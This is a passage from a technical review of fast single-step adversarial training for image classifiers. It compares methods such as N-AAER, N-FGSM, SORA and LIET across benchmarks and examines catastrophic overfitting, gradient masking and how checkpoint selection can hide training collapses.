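At 32/255 on CIFAR-10, N-AAER scores 8.46% under AutoAttack and RS-AAER 5.37%, both below the 10% that always naming the same class would score. AAER prevents the drop to zero at this budget, but the networks have no useful robustness. Even 20-step PGD training reached only 11.48%. The published figures for N-FGSM at this budget are hard to reconcile. It averaged 8.30% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 7.85 points, and 6.78% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If every run kept about 6% under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack, the PGD scores can't have varied that much.

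After 200 epochs of training at 8/255, RS-FGSM's robustness was 0.00%, compared with 36.05% for RS-AAER, 36.98% for N-FGSM and 37.38% for N-AAER. N-FGSM and N-AAER were both 10.93 points lower than after 30 epochs. Their robustness on new images declined without collapsing, which is a slower form of overfitting, and the AAER penalty did not reduce it.

#### The price of a single step

PGD training produced more robust models than AAER in all of these comparisons, though the margin varied by dataset. With a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, N-AAER reached 50.07% accuracy against 50-step PGD, while ten-step PGD training reached 53.70% but took 5.4 times as long per epoch. On SVHN at 12/255, N-AAER reached 26.87% and PGD training reached 37.65%, a much larger gap.

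Adding a second attack step does not always prevent a collapse. On SVHN, two-step PGD training averaged 20.68% at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 18.56 points, and 0.02% at 12/255.

#### Winners at one budget, failures at another

Several single-step methods did better than N-AAER at a perturbation budget of 8/255 but failed at 16/255. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from perturbations found earlier in training, scored 52.86% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 48.31% for N-AAER. At 16/255, FGSM-PGI fell to 4.16%, while N-AAER scored 28.20%. GAT dropped from 50.98% to 1.25% and NuAT from 50.10% to 3.29%.

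Lin and colleagues searched for suitable settings for FGSM-PGI at each budget, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its failure. They copied the figures for GAT and NuAT from de Jorge and colleagues. A ranking at 8/255 alone would put all three methods above N-AAER and would not show the failures that AAER is meant to prevent.

### One protocol for 21 methods

The FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in April 2026, compares methods only at 8/255. They rewrote every method in one codebase and trained each three times for 100 epochs, with the same network, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation. They allowed no extra training data and used softened labels and the checkpoint selection described earlier for every method.

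Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, N-AAER scored 47.38% and N-FGSM 47.77%. The standard deviations were 0.18 and 0.41 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, N-AAER was further behind, with 22.74% against 24.86%. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, even with only three runs of each method.

LIET scored 49.99% on CIFAR-10 and 26.64% on CIFAR-100, close to the 50.49% and 26.90% of PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-10 it took 2,605 seconds, 37% of the 7,027 seconds PGD training took. GradAlign took 5,612 seconds and scored 47.99%, only slightly higher than the score of N-FGSM, which took 1,941 seconds.

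The benchmark lists PGD training with and without weight averaging. The two versions take almost the same time to train, but without averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 44.33%. More than half of the single-step methods beat that, but none beats PGD training with averaging. The averaged version is the fair reference because the single-step methods also use averaging.

In this benchmark, "SSAT" means the method of Kim and colleagues, which checks shorter steps along the attack direction, although many papers use the label for single-step adversarial training in general. The method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.46% against 50-step PGD but only 38.33% against AutoAttack. This 13-point gap is more than twice that of N-FGSM and suggests that the method leaves some gradient masking.

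#### The missing N-AAER result

The benchmark's table for Tiny-ImageNet has no entry for N-AAER. Pan later listed the released result, an average of 8.74% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. If the result covers two runs, they must have scored about 16.98% and 0.50%, and 0.50% is the accuracy of random guessing among the dataset's 200 classes. If it covers three, one must have reached about 22%, higher than the average of any method in the comparison. The most likely explanation is therefore that there were two runs and one did no better than random guessing.

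Lin and colleagues had trained N-AAER on Tiny-ImageNet without such a failure, using very small penalty weights chosen for that dataset. Pan and Yao's paper doesn't list its penalty weights. Their softened labels may also need different weights, because softening changes the size of the logits and AAER penalises squared changes in logits. The poor results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet may therefore come from the penalty weights rather than the method.

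### How a benchmark can hide a collapse

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain FGSM training ends at 0.00% robust accuracy in the tests by Lin and colleagues but scores 37.28% under AutoAttack in the FastAT Benchmark. Most of the difference comes from the choice of weights to evaluate.

When a run collapses, choosing the best checkpoint still yields a network from before the collapse. Weight averaging keeps such a network available for longer. Pan examined the benchmark's released training curves and found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four of these runs and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights.

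This is a reasonable way to choose a network for use, since nobody would deploy the collapsed weights. A collapse still does harm, because the best weights then have to come from the smaller number of epochs before it. When Pan repeated plain FGSM training under this protocol, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 of 100. Such an early collapse probably explains much of the ten-point gap between plain FGSM and N-FGSM in the benchmark.

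But the benchmark barely tests AAER's main purpose. N-FGSM is normally stable on these datasets at 8/255, so the penalty has little to prevent, and selecting the best checkpoint would hide many failures. Testing whether the penalty still helps under a common protocol would require runs at 16/255 or above, with results reported for both the final and the best weights.

Checkpoint selection can also fail when gradient masking makes PGD-10 overestimate robustness. In the benchmark, ELLE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.74% against PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, and 32.46% against AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce the AutoAttack result. In the third run, the selection procedure apparently chose a network that resisted PGD-10 but had almost no robustness to AutoAttack.

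### Fixed settings on unfamiliar data

Teymourian and colleagues tested how well methods work on a new dataset without retuning. They kept SORA's settings and N-AAER's penalty weights the same across six datasets.

On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, the choice of method made little difference to accuracy under AutoAttack. SORA scored 43.83%, N-FGSM 43.95% and N-AAER 43.96%. The three were also within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-100.

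On PathMNIST, the dataset of bowel tissue, SORA scored 35.54%, while N-AAER scored 1.89% and N-FGSM 1.90%. N-AAER had scored 23.75% against PGD-10, so most of its apparent robustness came from masking. SORA also beat N-AAER on PathMNIST with three other convolutional networks, but it remained well below PGD training, which reached 50.70% with the PreActResNet-18.

The ImageNet-100 result is less decisive. SORA scored 18.56%, N-AAER 17.18% and N-FGSM 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues trained each method only once, so SORA's 1.4-point lead over N-AAER could be chance. Its lead in clean accuracy is much larger, at 57.26% against 48.26%.

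SORA scored lower than N-FGSM and N-AAER in two other tests. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28, it scored 14.31% under AutoAttack, while the other two both scored about 16.6%. On TissueMNIST, the dataset of kidney cells, it scored 47.06% at a budget of 3/255, while the other two both scored 48.15%. SORA's clean accuracy was higher in both tests, but its lower scores contradict the paper's statement that it matches or surpasses the best fast methods in every setting.

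On TissueMNIST with a PreActResNet-18, N-FGSM and N-AAER have identical averages and standard deviations for clean accuracy and for accuracy under each of the three attacks. This would happen if no batch contained an abnormal example, since the two methods would then make the same updates. A copying error is also possible, since the paper's table of tuning results lists N-FGSM's scores for N-AAER.

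#### How much tuning narrows the gap

Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the older methods on PathMNIST. They report these results only for PGD-10, an attack that overstates robustness when gradients are masked.

Tuning for PathMNIST raised N-AAER's accuracy on that dataset to 32.58%. Halving the attack step raised N-FGSM from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%. A much stronger penalty raised ELLE from 40.52% to 44.21% but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 45.10% to 40.70%. SORA averaged 43.56% on PathMNIST. Tuning therefore removes much of SORA's lead over N-FGSM and all of its lead over ELLE, at least against this attack. SORA, however, works on both datasets with a single setting.

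However, PathMNIST was not a new dataset for SORA. Teymourian and colleagues used it to choose the two settings that control how the step size adapts, because the step sizes stayed at their upper limit on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they increased one of these settings, the fixed numerator in the step-size formula, from 0.02 to 0.05, accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 19.90%.

They argue that the comparison is fair because they spent at least as much time tuning many of the older methods as they did tuning SORA. However, their description of the settings is not entirely clear. One appendix lists the same N-AAER penalty weights for every dataset. According to another, the older methods used published settings for ImageNet-100 where these existed, and Lin and colleagues had published separate N-AAER weights for that dataset. TissueMNIST is a cleaner test of how well the methods transfer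 to a new dataset, because nobody tuned any of them on it. SORA trailed slightly there.

#### Networks that stop looking at the image

In the search, AAER also failed in a way that differs from catastrophic overfitting. With six of the ten combinations of penalty weights on PathMNIST, the network had 18.64% accuracy both on clean images and under PGD-10 because, as Teymourian and colleagues explain, it gave every image the same class.

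The same thing seems to have happened on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where N-AAER averaged 33.03% clean accuracy with a standard deviation of 32.56 points. Two runs at 10% and one at 79% would produce those figures. The table also lists 43.96% accuracy for N-AAER under AutoAttack, which is higher than its clean accuracy. Both averages can't come from the same three networks, so the row can't be used to measure robustness.

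A penalty that is too strong could cause this failure, because a network can easily avoid changes in the logits by giving a constant output. Numerical problems could also cause it. ELLE has the same 18.64% on PathMNIST with a WideResNet-28, and Teymourian and colleagues saw ELLE's penalty overflow on that network. This failure and the probable guessing run on Tiny-ImageNet suggest that N-AAER can be fragile when its penalty weights don't suit the dataset or network. They also show that a final robust accuracy above zero doesn't prove that training succeeded.

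### The highest scores under the benchmark's protocol

In November 2026, Pan reported the highest AutoAttack accuracies so far for fast methods under the FastAT protocol. Pan's method, which resets collapsing weights to their running average, scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. LIET, to which Pan also contributed, scored 49.99%, 26.64% and 19.88%. PGD training with averaged weights scored 50.49%, 26.90% and 19.77%. Pan's method was level with PGD training on CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead on the other two datasets, in about half the training time. Pan took the scores for the other methods from the benchmark and did not retrain the models.

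Only the CIFAR-10 result provides evidence about the resets, which rescued one of four runs. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method never triggered a reset in its final runs, so the gains there come from the underlying training method. Four runs without a final collapse are also limited evidence of stability. Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

Tuning also determines the ranking here. The nuclear-norm penalty has a strength of 4.0 on CIFAR-10, 1.25 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Using 4.0 reduced accuracy to 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. An earlier combination of penalties averaged 26.10% on CIFAR-100, below LIET, and further adjustment raised this to 27.15%. Pan reports the search results as AutoAttack accuracy. If those scores also guided the choice of settings, the half-point lead over LIET is probably somewhat inflated.

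### Why the rankings disagree

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the main methods. The 16/255 results come from Lin and colleagues, and the PathMNIST results from Teymourian and colleagues. The other columns, including Pan's own runs, follow the FastAT protocol. PGD training uses ten steps in the 16/255 and PathMNIST columns and uses averaged weights in the FastAT columns.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 16/255, final weights | CIFAR-10, 8/255, FastAT | CIFAR-100, 8/255, FastAT | Training time on CIFAR-10, FastAT | PathMNIST, 8/255, settings from other tests or fixed |
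|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 0.00% | 43.09% | 21.42% | 1,902 s | 1.03% |
| N-FGSM | 19.06% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 1,941 s | 1.90% |
| N-AAER | 20.18% | 47.38% | 22.74% | 1,864 s | 1.89% |
| GradAlign | 19.60% | 47.99% | 25.37% | 5,612 s | 0.77% |
| LIET | – | 49.99% | 26.64% | 2,605 s | – |
| SORA | – | – | – | – | 35.54% |
| Pan's method with resets | – | 50.45% | 27.15% | about 3,800 s | – |
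| PGD training | 22.29% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 7,027 s | 50.70% |

The 16/255 column mainly measures whether training avoids collapse at a large budget when researchers can tune for it. The FastAT columns measure how good a network researchers can recover from a run at a moderate budget. The PathMNIST column measures whether settings chosen largely on other data still work, though SORA's settings come partly from PathMNIST itself. A method can therefore do well in one column and badly in another. GradAlign, for example, is close to N-AAER at 16/255 but collapses on PathMNIST.

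Scores from different columns can't be combined into one ranking, even for the same dataset and budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, N-FGSM scores 44.43% under AutoAttack in tests by Lin and colleagues, 43.95% in tests by Teymourian and colleagues, and 47.77% in the FastAT Benchmark. The benchmark's score is three to four points higher because the benchmark uses longer training, softened labels and weight averaging. That difference is larger than the gap between most of the leading methods. SORA's 43.83% on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that it is worse than LIET, which scores 49.99%. Nobody has published a SORA result under the FastAT protocol.

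The ranking also depends on the attack. Against 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET has the highest accuracy at 55.97%, while Pan's method and NuAT both have 54.63%. Under AutoAttack, Pan's method comes first and LIET third. AutoAttack is the more reliable test, but the reversal shows that the top methods differ only slightly.

Methods are hard to compare even under one attack, because most have a setting that trades accuracy on clean images for robustness. When Teymourian and colleagues raised SORA's step limit from 2ε to 2.5ε on CIFAR-10, accuracy against PGD-10 rose from 48.70% to 49.36% and clean accuracy fell from 79.84% to 75.87%. That gain in robustness is larger than N-AAER's lead over N-FGSM in most of N-AAER's original tests. At 16/255, N-FGSM was about two points more accurate than SORA against PGD-10 (29.23% and 27.12%) but about six points less accurate on clean images (61.20% and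 67.66%), so the better method depends on how much clean accuracy a user would give up for that robustness.
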